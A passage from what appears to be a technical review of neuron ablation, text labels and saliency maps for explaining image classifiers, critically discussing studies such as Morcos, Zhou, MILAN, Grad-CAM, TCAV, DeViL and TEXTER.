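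If a network ends with average pooling and one linear layer, the effect of removing a neuron in the last layer before pooling can be calculated from its activation and its weights in the linear layer. Let a be the neuron's pooled activation on an image, and w_c and w_r its weights for the correct class and a rival class. Removing the neuron reduces the correct class's lead over the rival by a(w_c − w_r), so the rival scores higher only if this reduction exceeds the original lead.

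Redundant neurons can look useless when they are removed one at a time. Suppose a classifier scores "yellow warbler" 4 points above another class, and two neurons that respond to yellow heads each add 3 points to that lead. Removing either neuron leaves the warbler ahead by 1 point, so accuracy doesn't change. Removing both puts the other class ahead by 2. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warns that removing neurons one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss a property that is critical to the network.

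Ablation can also put the network into a state that never occurred in training. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, point out that fixing a neuron at a very unlikely value would probably cause drastic damage. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, they compared setting neurons to zero with setting them to their average value at each location. Using the average did more damage, although it might seem the more typical value. This is possibly because these networks replace negative values with zero, which makes zero a common output, while a constant average passes a weak version of the neuron's signal to later layers on every image. But zero is an unusual value for a neuron that is active on nearly every image, so setting it to zero may exaggerate how much it matters.

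A third problem is that overall accuracy can hide severe damage to one class. Guo and Farrell's totals over all bird species have this weakness. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some neurons matter for most classes, others only for specific classes, and some for none. This difference was central to a dispute about whether selective neurons matter at all.

### The dispute over selective neurons

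Morcos and colleagues asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class are more important than others. They measured class selectivity as:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all classes. The researchers then ablated neurons in three networks and measured the effect on test loss.

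In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, more selective neurons tended to be less important (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers. In its later layers, and in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or searching for the inputs that activate a neuron most, may be misleading. If so, much of the work on labels describes neurons that could be removed with little effect on the network's predictions.

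Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring accuracy for each class separately. One neuron in the fifth layer of an AlexNet scene classifier responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing a neuron for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in that layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

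The largest of 365 changes would be above zero even if ablation only changed answers at random, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues provided one by randomly rotating the layer's output and removing single directions from the result. Accuracy on the most affected class fell less than when they removed actual neurons. They also removed groups of neurons, each time adding the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five neurons lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons had a negligible effect.

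Zhou and colleagues also found that removing selective neurons hurts overall accuracy less than removing other neurons, but hurts accuracy on individual classes the most. Leavitt and Morcos note that the class that loses accuracy is not always the one the neuron is most selective for.

Class selectivity also doesn't measure how well a label fits. Suppose a neuron in a classifier of 200 bird species is equally active on every species with a short beak and inactive on the rest. If 100 species have short beaks, its class selectivity is only 0.34, although "short beak" describes it perfectly. A neuron that responds in the same way to yellow heads, which 20 species have, would score 0.83. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features and that their result may not extend to it.

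Ablation can show whether a trained network depends on selective neurons, but not whether the network had to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises class selectivity. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of around 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. Further checks suggested that the penalty had not merely moved the selectivity into mixtures of neurons.

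This is strong evidence that a network can classify images well without class-selective neurons, but Zhou and colleagues' results show that an ordinary network does use the ones it has. How much a network relies on single neurons depends on how it was trained. When Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the fifth-layer neurons at each training step, the finished network had far fewer neurons that matched a concept, and removing any one of them did much less damage to the worst-hit class.

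### Twenty neurons for each class

Bau and colleagues extended the class-by-class approach to groups of neurons in a VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy for that class on the training images. They then removed groups of neurons and tested the network on other images. The table adds larger groups to the earlier ski resort result for four neurons. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this class.

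| Neurons removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network loses nearly all its ability to recognise ski resorts when 20 neurons are removed, but keeps most of it when only those 20 remain. The other classes show the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important neurons lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

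Each of the 365 classes has its own top 20, so classes have to share these neurons, and an average neuron is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. This fits labels such as "snow" and "tree", which name things found in many kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues found that neurons ranking among the top four for many classes match their concepts better than neurons that matter for one class or none. They conclude that the object detectors are not a coincidence and that the network splits scene recognition into simpler problems.

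The labels add little to this evidence, because the researchers chose the neurons by how much removing them harmed predictions and only then read the labels. Snow, mountains, trees and houses seem right for a ski resort, but a reader could probably also make sense of "sky", "person" or "fence". It would be more convincing to choose neurons by their labels and then check whether removing them has the effect expected from those labels.

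### Choosing neurons by their labels

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the paper that introduced MILAN, reports an experiment on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe the network's neurons, sorted the neurons by properties of the descriptions, such as the number of adjectives, and removed them 2% at a time. Accuracy fell faster than with random removal when they started with neurons whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combined very different things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes".

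Layer depth may explain part of this. Neurons with adjectives in their descriptions were most common in early layers, and those with dissimilar words were most common in late ones. In all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, ablation did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Comparing neurons within the same layer would show whether their descriptions help predict the damage once depth is accounted for.

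Hernandez and colleagues suspect that neurons with mixed descriptions make a network easier to fool. One neuron, whose description covers animals and vehicles, strongly influences the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". ImageNet's "amphibian" class consists of amphibious vehicles, but Hernandez and colleagues treat it as an animal class. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian". That is a reasonable prediction for a picture of a military vehicle, so it is poor evidence that the network confused animals with vehicles.

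In their most informative experiment, they tried to repair a classifier. They trained a new ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each, and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the images. Each of the 1,000 test images carried a randomly chosen class name, which was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without misleading text.

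MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. The researchers removed these neurons in order, starting with those that mattered least on held-out training images.

| Neurons removed | Change in accuracy on images with misleading text |
|---|---|
| 13 text neurons | +4.9 points |
| 8 text neurons, number chosen without the misleading images | +3.1 points |
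| Neurons in the same kind of order, regardless of label | less than +1 point |

The 4.9-point gain is equal to 49 more correct answers and recovers a little under half of the gap. The 3.1-point figure is a fairer estimate of what a developer could achieve in practice, without the misleading images to help decide where to stop. The most important result is the control in the last row, which shows that the labels identified neurons whose removal helped, and that removing dispensable neurons was not enough. However, the experiment used one small network and artificial text, and the paper doesn't report how much the gain varies between training runs.

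The order of removal may have limited the gain. Half of the held-out training images carried the correct class name, so a neuron that the network used heavily for reading would have seemed important. The procedure would then remove such neurons last, although they probably do the most harm when the text is wrong.

### Faces in networks trained on blurred faces

Labels can also help audit a network without removing neurons. Some developers blur faces in training photographs to protect privacy. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to check whether networks trained on such photographs still develop neurons for faces. They labelled the same selection of neurons in 12 networks trained on a blurred version of ImageNet and in their counterparts trained on the ordinary version. They then used unblurred images to inspect every neuron whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth".

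The ordinary networks had 213 neurons selective for human faces, and those trained on images with blurred faces had 142, a third fewer. Some neurons in the second group seemed to prefer women's faces or Asian faces, though not exclusively. These networks may still have face neurons because they learned from faces that the blurring missed, or because their detectors for animal faces also respond to human ones.

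Both counts could be too low, since the search misses any face neuron that MILAN describes in other words. More importantly, the counts are based only on what activates the neurons. A network could have a neuron that responds to Asian faces without this affecting any of its classifications. To find out whether the neuron affects them, an auditor would have to remove it and compare the predictions for photographs of different people.

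### Removing the concept from the image

*LINE* changes the image and leaves the network intact. It took photographs that strongly activate a neuron in the last layer of a ResNet-50, instructed an image-editing model to remove the labelled concept, and measured the neuron's activation again. Removing a volcano or a steam train lowered the activation of the neurons with those labels to nearly zero. Altering or removing a barometer also reduced the activation of the "barometer" neuron.

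The editing model did not always work as intended. For one neuron, it failed to remove the concept from some images, and for another, activation rose after one of six edits. The edited images sometimes differed in resolution from the originals, which can lower activations by itself. *LINE* notes this effect in its edits of larger numbers of images. The researchers also selected neurons strongly associated with their labels, so the volcano and the steam train are better seen as successful examples than as an estimate of how often labels pass.

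Two controls would make the check more convincing. The editing model could reproduce each photograph without removing anything, to measure the effect of the processing, and it could remove a different object of similar size. Even then, a fall in activation wouldn't show that the label is exact. Removing a volcano also removes a cone-shaped mountain and perhaps smoke, either of which could be activating the neuron.

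Removing the labelled object from an image and measuring the change in the neuron's activation tests whether the object causes the activation. It doesn't measure the neuron's role in the classifier's decision. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, multiplying the change in the neuron's pooled activation by its class weight gives its contribution to the change in the class score. Suppose removing a volcano from the image lowers the neuron's activation from 2.0 to 0.1, and the neuron's weight for the class "volcano" is 1.5. The neuron then accounts for 2.85 points of the fall in the volcano score. If the score falls by 10 points in total, most of the effect passes through other neurons.

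### Labels for inputs and labels for effects

"Volcano" in this example is an input-based label, which describes what activates a neuron. An output-based label describes how the neuron's activity affects the predictions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng argued in 2025 that a neuron may need both. The labels in *LINE* and *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, both from 2026, are input-based. DiffExplainer and DEXTER, two methods from 2025 that *LINE* uses for comparison, are also input-based. They adjust the prompt of an image generator until its pictures activate a neuron strongly.

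*LINE* combines the two perspectives in one experiment. It selects neurons that are associated with the class "bathing cap" but respond to something other than the cap itself, then labels them in the usual way. The class determines which neurons to examine, but the labels still describe only what activates them.

Ablating a neuron can directly provide an output-based label for it, namely the classes that lose the most accuracy. Zhou and colleagues give examples of how the two kinds of label compare.

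| What activates the neuron | Classes that suffer most from its removal |
|---|---|
| Beds | Youth hostel, bedroom |
| Waterfalls | Waterfall, fountain, hot spring |
| Trade signs on a white background | Ambulance, tow truck, pop bottle |

The first two pairs are easy to guess from each other, but a reader who knew only the third neuron's input-based label would hardly think of pop bottles. To measure how predictable the relationship is, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to guess which class would be hit hardest by removing a neuron, based on the neuron's overlap scores with all of Network Dissection's concepts. They fitted it to neurons from three networks and tested it on neurons from two others. It was right for 38.7% of them, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. What activates a neuron is thus a useful but unreliable clue to the effect of removing it, and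 a reader who has only the best-matching word has less information than this model had.

The weakness of an output-based label is that it may not explain anything. "Lowers accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles" is accurate, but only the input-based label shows what the three have in common. An explanation such as "This is a yellow warbler because it has a yellow head" is correct only if both kinds of label are correct.

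### A hypothesis that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that claims about single neurons are often too vague for any experiment to refute. They show how to improve one in steps. The first version, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function", makes no specific prediction. The second, "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons", makes one, but finding such neurons wouldn't show that the network uses them. A better version is that removing these neurons should lower test accuracy.

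The strongest version of the test also requires predicting on which images accuracy will fall, and by how much. For example, removing a neuron for curves should reduce accuracy on images with round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. The test must also include a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves in a mixture of neurons. If that is correct, removing the mixture should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

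Later work meets this standard only in part. MILAN's text experiment comes closest, because the researchers used the labels to choose which neurons to remove, tested a specific kind of image, and ruled out an obvious alternative explanation with a control. But they didn't test whether the effect grows with a neuron's selectivity for text, or compare single neurons with mixtures of neurons. *LINE* makes a prediction that can fail, but only about what activates the neuron. Zhou and colleagues had earlier related a neuron's selectivity to the damage caused by removing it, and had compared neurons with random mixtures, though not with mixtures fitted to a concept.

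For the yellow-head neuron, a full test would start by measuring how well several neurons follow yellow heads. Removing the best of them should cost the most accuracy on photographs with a visible yellow head, and little on photographs of the same species with the head hidden. One would then fit a direction d to yellow heads, scale it to length one, and remove it from the layer's output x at every location:

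x′ = x − (x · d) d

The subtraction can produce values the layer never outputs, which could distort this comparison. With x = (1, 0) and d = (0.71, 0.71), the result is about (0.5, −0.5), although the layer has no negative activations. Removing other directions of similar strength would show how much of the damage comes from such values. If removing the fitted direction still did much more damage than removing the best neuron, "yellow head" would be a correct label for that neuron but a poor account of how the network uses information about yellow heads. Fong and Vedaldi's results for combinations of neurons suggest this could happen.

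## Text labels and saliency maps compared

After an ablation shows that a classifier relies on a neuron, a developer must still decide whether to report this with a saliency map or a text label. A saliency map shows where the evidence lies in one photograph, while a label names what activates the neuron in any photograph. Either can be correct but omit the detail needed to tell two species apart.

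### The same region, different reasons

Golden-crowned and white-crowned sparrows look much alike apart from the crown. Suppose a toy classifier has one neuron for each crown colour, with a weight of 1.5 for the matching species and zero for the other. Each feature map has four cells. The bird's head fills the top left cell, where the matching neuron has a value of 8.

| Photograph | Heat map, top left | Heat map, other cells | Contribution of "golden crown" | Contribution of "white crown" |
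|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-crowned sparrow | 12 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| White-crowned sparrow | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The two heat maps are identical. Laid over the photographs, they show that the crown mattered, but not whether it was the crown's colour, stripes or shape. If the labels are correct, they show that it was the colour.

Text fails in the reverse case. Suppose another photograph shows a white-crowned sparrow with a yellow leaf in the bottom right corner, and the leaf drives the "golden crown" neuron to 12. Average pooling reduces this to 3.0 regardless of the leaf's position, so the neuron adds 4.5 to the golden-crowned score and outweighs the 3.0 from the white crown. The template then produces "This is a golden-crowned sparrow because it has a golden crown". A reader can see that the statement is false but can't tell from it what caused the error, whereas the heat map would peak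 on the leaf.

Some reasons for a classification don't correspond to any particular part of the image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that heat maps can't assign a photograph's contrast or lighting to particular pixels. The maps also show little about missing features. When a network fails to recognize a horse, its map for "horse" is usually almost empty, and a viewer has to guess what was lacking.

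Heat maps are also hard to generalise from. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat photographs whose maps highlight the ears to different degrees. To find out how much ears matter for the class "cat", a person would have to judge many such maps by eye.

### Grad-CAM and lists of neuron names

Class activation maps need a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, remove this restriction by replacing the class weight with a gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a value in the feature map changed slightly. For neuron k and class c, they average the gradient over all Z locations:

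α_k,c = (1/Z) Σ_x,y ∂S_c / ∂f_k(x,y)

Here S_c is the class score before the softmax. The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

G_c(x,y) = max(0, Σ_k α_k,c f_k(x,y))

In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient at every location is the class weight divided by Z, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map up to a constant factor, except that it sets negative values to zero. The map in the three-neuron warbler example was 12.2, 0.2, −1.8 and 0.2. Grad-CAM would turn this into 3.05, 0.05, 0 and 0.05, which removes the evidence against the warbler in the bottom left cell. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients, which would highlight only that cell.

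In a network with more layers after the last convolutional one, such as VGG-16, the gradient only linearly approximates what those layers do. But using the gradient avoids changing or retraining the network, which would make it somewhat less accurate.

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to investigate the errors of a VGG-16 they had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The model misclassified several female doctors and male nurses, and the maps peaked on faces and hairstyles. The researchers suspected a gender stereotype and counted the training images, finding that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the genders within each class without increasing the total number of images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps showed only which regions mattered. The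 researchers used their own knowledge to infer that the relevant property was gender, and the count and retraining supported that interpretation.

A later version of Grad-CAM generates text from the same weights. It uses Network Dissection to name the neurons in the last convolutional layer, then lists the names of those with the highest and lowest values of α for a class. The neurons with the lowest values represent concepts that count against the class, which Guo and Farrell's "because" template can't express.

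These names can be misleading about a single photograph. In a network with one linear layer after pooling, α depends only on the class weights, so the list is the same for every photograph and can include neurons that are inactive in the current one. Multiplying each α by the neuron's pooled activation, as Guo and Farrell do with class weights, removes the inactive neurons. The combined heat map also doesn't show which region goes with which name. A separate map of α_k,c f_k(x,y) for each named neuron would show this. In the sparrow example, the map for "golden crown" would highlight the leaf.

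### Maps that ignore the network

A heat map can look convincing without depending on the network it is supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled class labels and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can memorise its training images without learning how images relate to their true classes. If a method produces much the same map after either change, the map can't reveal what the network has learned.

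Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient for each pixel but sets negative values to zero at every activation layer on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same when the researchers randomised the weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail, also failed.

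Two other methods, integrated gradients and a simpler one, gave mixed results. Both multiply a gradient by the input image. After randomisation, the values changed sign, so pixels that had counted for a class could now count against it. But the bird's outline in the test photograph was still visible, because the image is a factor in the product. A viewer who looks only at the outline could mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

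The failure of Guided Grad-CAM also affects how we interpret earlier experiments with people. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 raters visualisations for photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which kind each visualisation depicted. Raters were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation alone. In another experiment, 54 raters compared visualisations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Raters thus preferred the better network even when the method produced maps that barely change when the network's weights are randomised, perhaps because the two architectures produce outlines of different quality.

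*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualifies these tests by showing that the result of the weight test depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight the object. The study therefore used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, so the earlier failure of guided backpropagation does not mean its maps are never informative.

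The original tests are still in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects, and *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, repeats the negative verdict on guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights of a transformer designed to be interpretable, finds that its maps change substantially, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. The test does not establish this, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight regions the model does not use.

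A more direct check is to cover patches of a photograph one at a time and measure how the class score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.254 between these changes and Grad-CAM maps. This was higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, but still low.

### What people learn from the maps

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a saliency map what a network relied on to classify an image. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a word written at the bottom. For one network the word always matched the class, and for others it was often wrong. The researchers then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without words to estimate whether it relied on the picture or the word.

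Fifty Mechanical Turk workers saw saliency maps from two of the networks. The maps were made with integrated gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. For each set of four photographs, the workers rated the importance of the picture and of the word. The maps correctly conveyed which was more important only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The two kinds of map never both conveyed the right answer.

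This task should have suited heat maps, since the word always occupied a separate part of the photograph and location alone could distinguish the two reasons. The methods used to make the maps may partly explain the poor results. Written letters have sharp edges, and Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from integrated gradients preserve the structure of the image whether or not the network uses it.

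Kim and colleagues' own method, TCAV, reports a number for a named concept. The user supplies examples of the concept, such as striped objects, and a linear classifier learns to separate their activations in one layer from those of random images. This gives a direction v in the space of activations. The method then measures how the score of class c would change if an image's activations moved slightly in that direction:

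sensitivity = ∇S_c · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this sensitivity is positive. A random set of images also yields a direction, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ consistently from 0.5.

In the experiment with written words, the TCAV scores closely followed the estimated importance of the picture and the word. But the researchers compared these computed scores with people's readings of saliency maps. They did not ask a second group of people to judge the same networks from TCAV scores. TCAV also started with the two right candidates, "picture" and "word", whereas a labelling method has to find the concept itself.

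Alqaraawi and colleagues studied a more realistic use. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a VGG-16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 test photographs. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's results: six objects it had detected correctly, three it had missed and three it had reported by mistake. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for the examples, but not for the test photograph. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels.

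Participants who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045), or about 8.5 correct answers out of 14 instead of 7.7. The network classified ten of the 14 photographs as containing the animal, so a participant who always predicted a detection would have scored 71%, better than either group. The participants didn't know this proportion, but their lower scores show that they had learned little about the network.

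The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map could highlight, such as legs and ears, compared with 54.6% without maps. The others were properties such as background, colour and image quality. The maps may therefore have drawn attention away from some causes of errors.

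Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4% for correctly detected animals, 46.9% for false reports and 36.7% for missed animals. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures of 49.2% for false reports and 43.8% for missed animals, which fit the overall results if they describe only the group that saw maps. In that case, the maps made almost no difference for correct detections and helped most with missed animals, where accuracy rose from about 30% to 44%. This is tentative because there were only four photographs of missed animals and the study was not designed to compare outcome types.

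### DeViL: a sentence for each location

A method that produces both text and a heat map could show what a network detects and where. *DeVil* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) uses words to describe the network's output at a single location, but the description covers all of a layer's neurons together rather than a single neuron.

The method, DeViL, connects an image classifier to a language model through a small translation network. This network converts the classifier's numbers into ten vectors, which the language model treats as the beginning of a text and continues with a description. Training changes only the translation network, which learns from three million captioned photographs collected from the web.

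The method is meant to describe single locations in an image, but the captions it learns from describe whole photographs. During training, it therefore averages each layer's output over locations, but randomly leaves out some locations and some entire layers. This prepares the translation network for the sparse input it will receive later. Leaving out layers was essential for describing a single layer's output. On a measure of agreement with human captions, these descriptions scored 4.7 when training left out nothing, 73.7 when it left out layers, and 75.9 when it also left out locations.

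The heat map comes from the same model. The user chooses a word, such as "zebra", and the method computes the probability the language model assigns to that word given the output at each location. Because the user can choose any word, the map can show concepts that aren't among the classifier's classes. In one network, a zebra photograph gave a strong map for "zebra" in a late layer, "animal" in a middle layer and "pattern" in an earlier one.

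DeViL can also label individual neurons when given the combined features of a neuron's 15 top-activating images. On MILAN's collection of human descriptions, its average BERTScore was 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. ClipCap, an ordinary captioning model trained on the same descriptions, scored 0.381. Little of the gain over MILAN on this measure is therefore due to anything specific to DeViL, although DeViL led ClipCap more clearly on the other text measures.

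Dani and colleagues compared the heat maps with Grad-CAM by removing the highlighted pixels from a photograph, most important first, and measuring how quickly the class probability fell. They also did the reverse, adding the pixels to an empty image. A lower score is better for deletion, and a higher score is better for insertion.

| Layer of ResNet-50 | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, DeViL | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, DeViL |
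|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.342 | 0.466 | 0.763 | 0.697 |
| 39 | 0.465 | 0.494 | 0.677 | 0.661 |
| 21 | 0.405 | 0.484 | 0.593 | 0.635 |

Grad-CAM was better on five of the six scores. This is unsurprising because the gradient depends on how the network computes the class score, while DeViL uses only the activations. DeViL's descriptions and maps show what information the layer contains, whether or not the decision depends on it. In the sparrow example, DeViL could report a golden crown at one location even if the crown did not affect the class score.

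### TEXTER: selecting features before describing them

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto try to close this gap in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025). Their method, TEXTER, first identifies the neurons behind a prediction and only then looks for words. It works as follows:

1. Integrated gradients estimate how much each neuron contributed to the class score, and the method keeps the top six.
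2. Feature visualisation with MACO creates an image that activates these six neurons as strongly as possible. Yamauchi and colleagues call it a concept image.
3. The classifier processes the concept image, and a linear mapping converts its output into CLIP's vector space.
4. The method compares the result with 130 candidate phrases and returns the three that fit best.

For the last layer of a ResNet, the first step gives the same contribution that Guo and Farrell use. Only one linear layer follows pooling, so integrated gradients starting from zero equal the pooled activation times the class weight. GPT-3.5 Turbo then writes 100 candidate phrases that suit the predicted class in general, and Qwen2.5-VL writes another 30 after receiving the photograph and the class name.

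Text-To-Concept, an earlier method, compares the whole photograph with the phrases. For one photograph that a network classified as containing a person, it returned "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while TEXTER returned "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". TEXTER's list is a much more plausible explanation of "person", and TEXTER's first step is meant to leave out the car.

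The researchers checked whether the classifier assigns the concept image to the same class as the original photograph. A ResNet-50 did so in 92% of cases, and a vision transformer in only 11%. Using units of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons raised the vision transformer's figure to 99% but lowered the ResNet-50's to 83%. A high figure shows that the selected neurons or units are enough to produce the prediction, but not that the phrases describe them correctly.

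The next table gives the ResNet-50 results for the phrases themselves. The similarity scores use ImageNet photographs, and the last two columns use photographs from PASCAL VOC, whose images often contain several kinds of object.

| Source of the phrases | Similarity to concept image | Similarity to photograph | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the candidates | 0.231 | 0.308 | 0.482 | 0.300 |
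| Text-To-Concept | 0.231 | 0.317 | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| TEXTER | 0.238 | 0.311 | 0.490 | 0.280 |

Each method scores highest on the image it uses to choose its phrases. TEXTER selects phrases that fit the concept image according to CLIP, and the first column measures almost the same thing. Yamauchi and colleagues argue that similarity to the photograph measures only how well a phrase describes the picture. That is fair, but their alternative assumes that the concept image captures the reason for the prediction.

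The insertion and deletion scores are more independent. A segmentation model finds the region that matches each phrase, and the researchers add or remove that region and measure the class score. TEXTER did best in all five networks they tested, but its advantage over random phrases was often small. For insertion, the advantage ranged from 0.008 in the ResNet-50 to 0.042 in a ResNet-50 trained without class labels.

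This test is also fundamentally limited for comparing text with heat maps, because it turns each phrase back into a region. "Golden crown" and "white crown" would cover the same pixels and score the same, even though only one of them can be the reason. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of "cat body" and "striped pattern". The test can detect that a phrase points to the wrong place, but it can't check whether the information that text adds to a heat map is correct.

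TEXTER can also explain a class the network didn't choose. When a network mistook a water snake for a stick insect, the method returned "slender antennae" for the stick insect and "slithering through vegetation" for the snake. The first phrase suggests that twigs in the background looked like an insect's limbs. The phrases give no location, so a heat map for each class could test this by showing whether the evidence for the stick insect lies on the twigs.

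### Equivalent tests for text

Labels have passed some tests of this kind, but mostly at the level of individual neurons. In La Rosa and colleagues' randomisation test, which used untrained networks for comparison, the labels for high activations passed, but most of those for the lowest range failed. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's labels to partly repair a classifier that, like Kim's, was trained on photographs with class names written into them. The labels therefore helped with the kind of problem that people failed to recognise from heat maps. But the evidence is the network's accuracy after ablation, which doesn't show that a person who read the labels would have diagnosed the problem.

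A randomisation test for sentences would keep the neuron labels and shuffle the class weights. In Guo and Farrell's method, shuffling changes the importance of each neuron, so the sentence should change too. People could then rate the new sentences. If they accepted nearly as many attributes as before, their ratings would be no evidence about how the network reached its decision.

DeViL and TEXTER would need similar checks. A language model can write a reasonable caption from any features that preserve the photograph's content, even if the classifier's final layer is random. Randomising that layer would change which neurons produce TEXTER's concept image, but the candidate list would still contain phrases written for whatever class the network then predicted, and many of them would sound appropriate by chance.

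The experiments with people measured different things, so their results can't be combined to rank text against maps. Kim and colleagues tested whether participants found the right reason, and Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether participants could predict the network's output. The maps helped little or not at all with either task. The 41.5% who chose the sentences in the bird study expressed only a preference.

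With small changes, Alqaraawi's task could provide a fair comparison. Four groups would see the same example photographs with heat maps, with sentences, with both, or with neither, and everyone would predict the network's output on the same new photographs. The set should include pairs like the two sparrows, in which only the "what" distinguishes the classes, and cases like the yellow leaf, in which only the "where" reveals the mistake. After finishing the task, participants would say which kind of explanation they preferred.

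### When an explanation sounds better than it is

The sentence "This is a yellow warbler because it has a yellow head" reads the same whether the label's correlation with the neuron is 0.8 or 0.1. Models that write freely can also name things that a classifier of still images has no obvious way to detect. TEXTER's phrases for a photograph of two bee-eaters included "mating display" and "pair bonding behavior". A reader could conclude that the network recognised what the birds were doing, when it may have responded only to two birds close together.

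Such phrases can seem right to a reader because they fit the class, even if they have nothing to do with the network. In TEXTER's own evaluation, random phrases from the list matched the ResNet-50's photographs almost as well as the selected phrases did, with similarities of 0.308 and 0.311 respectively. The scored text also contains the class name, which makes the random and selected phrases look somewhat more alike than they are.

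Evidence from other fields suggests that explanations can raise trust more than they should. Alqaraawi and colleagues summarise a study by Bussone's group in which primary care physicians used a system for diagnosing balance disorders. Those who received fuller explanations relied on it too much, accepting its results even though they knew it could be wrong. In a study by Lai and Tan, people tried to identify fake reviews with a classifier's help. Highlighting words increased their trust in its predictions even when the highlighted words were random.

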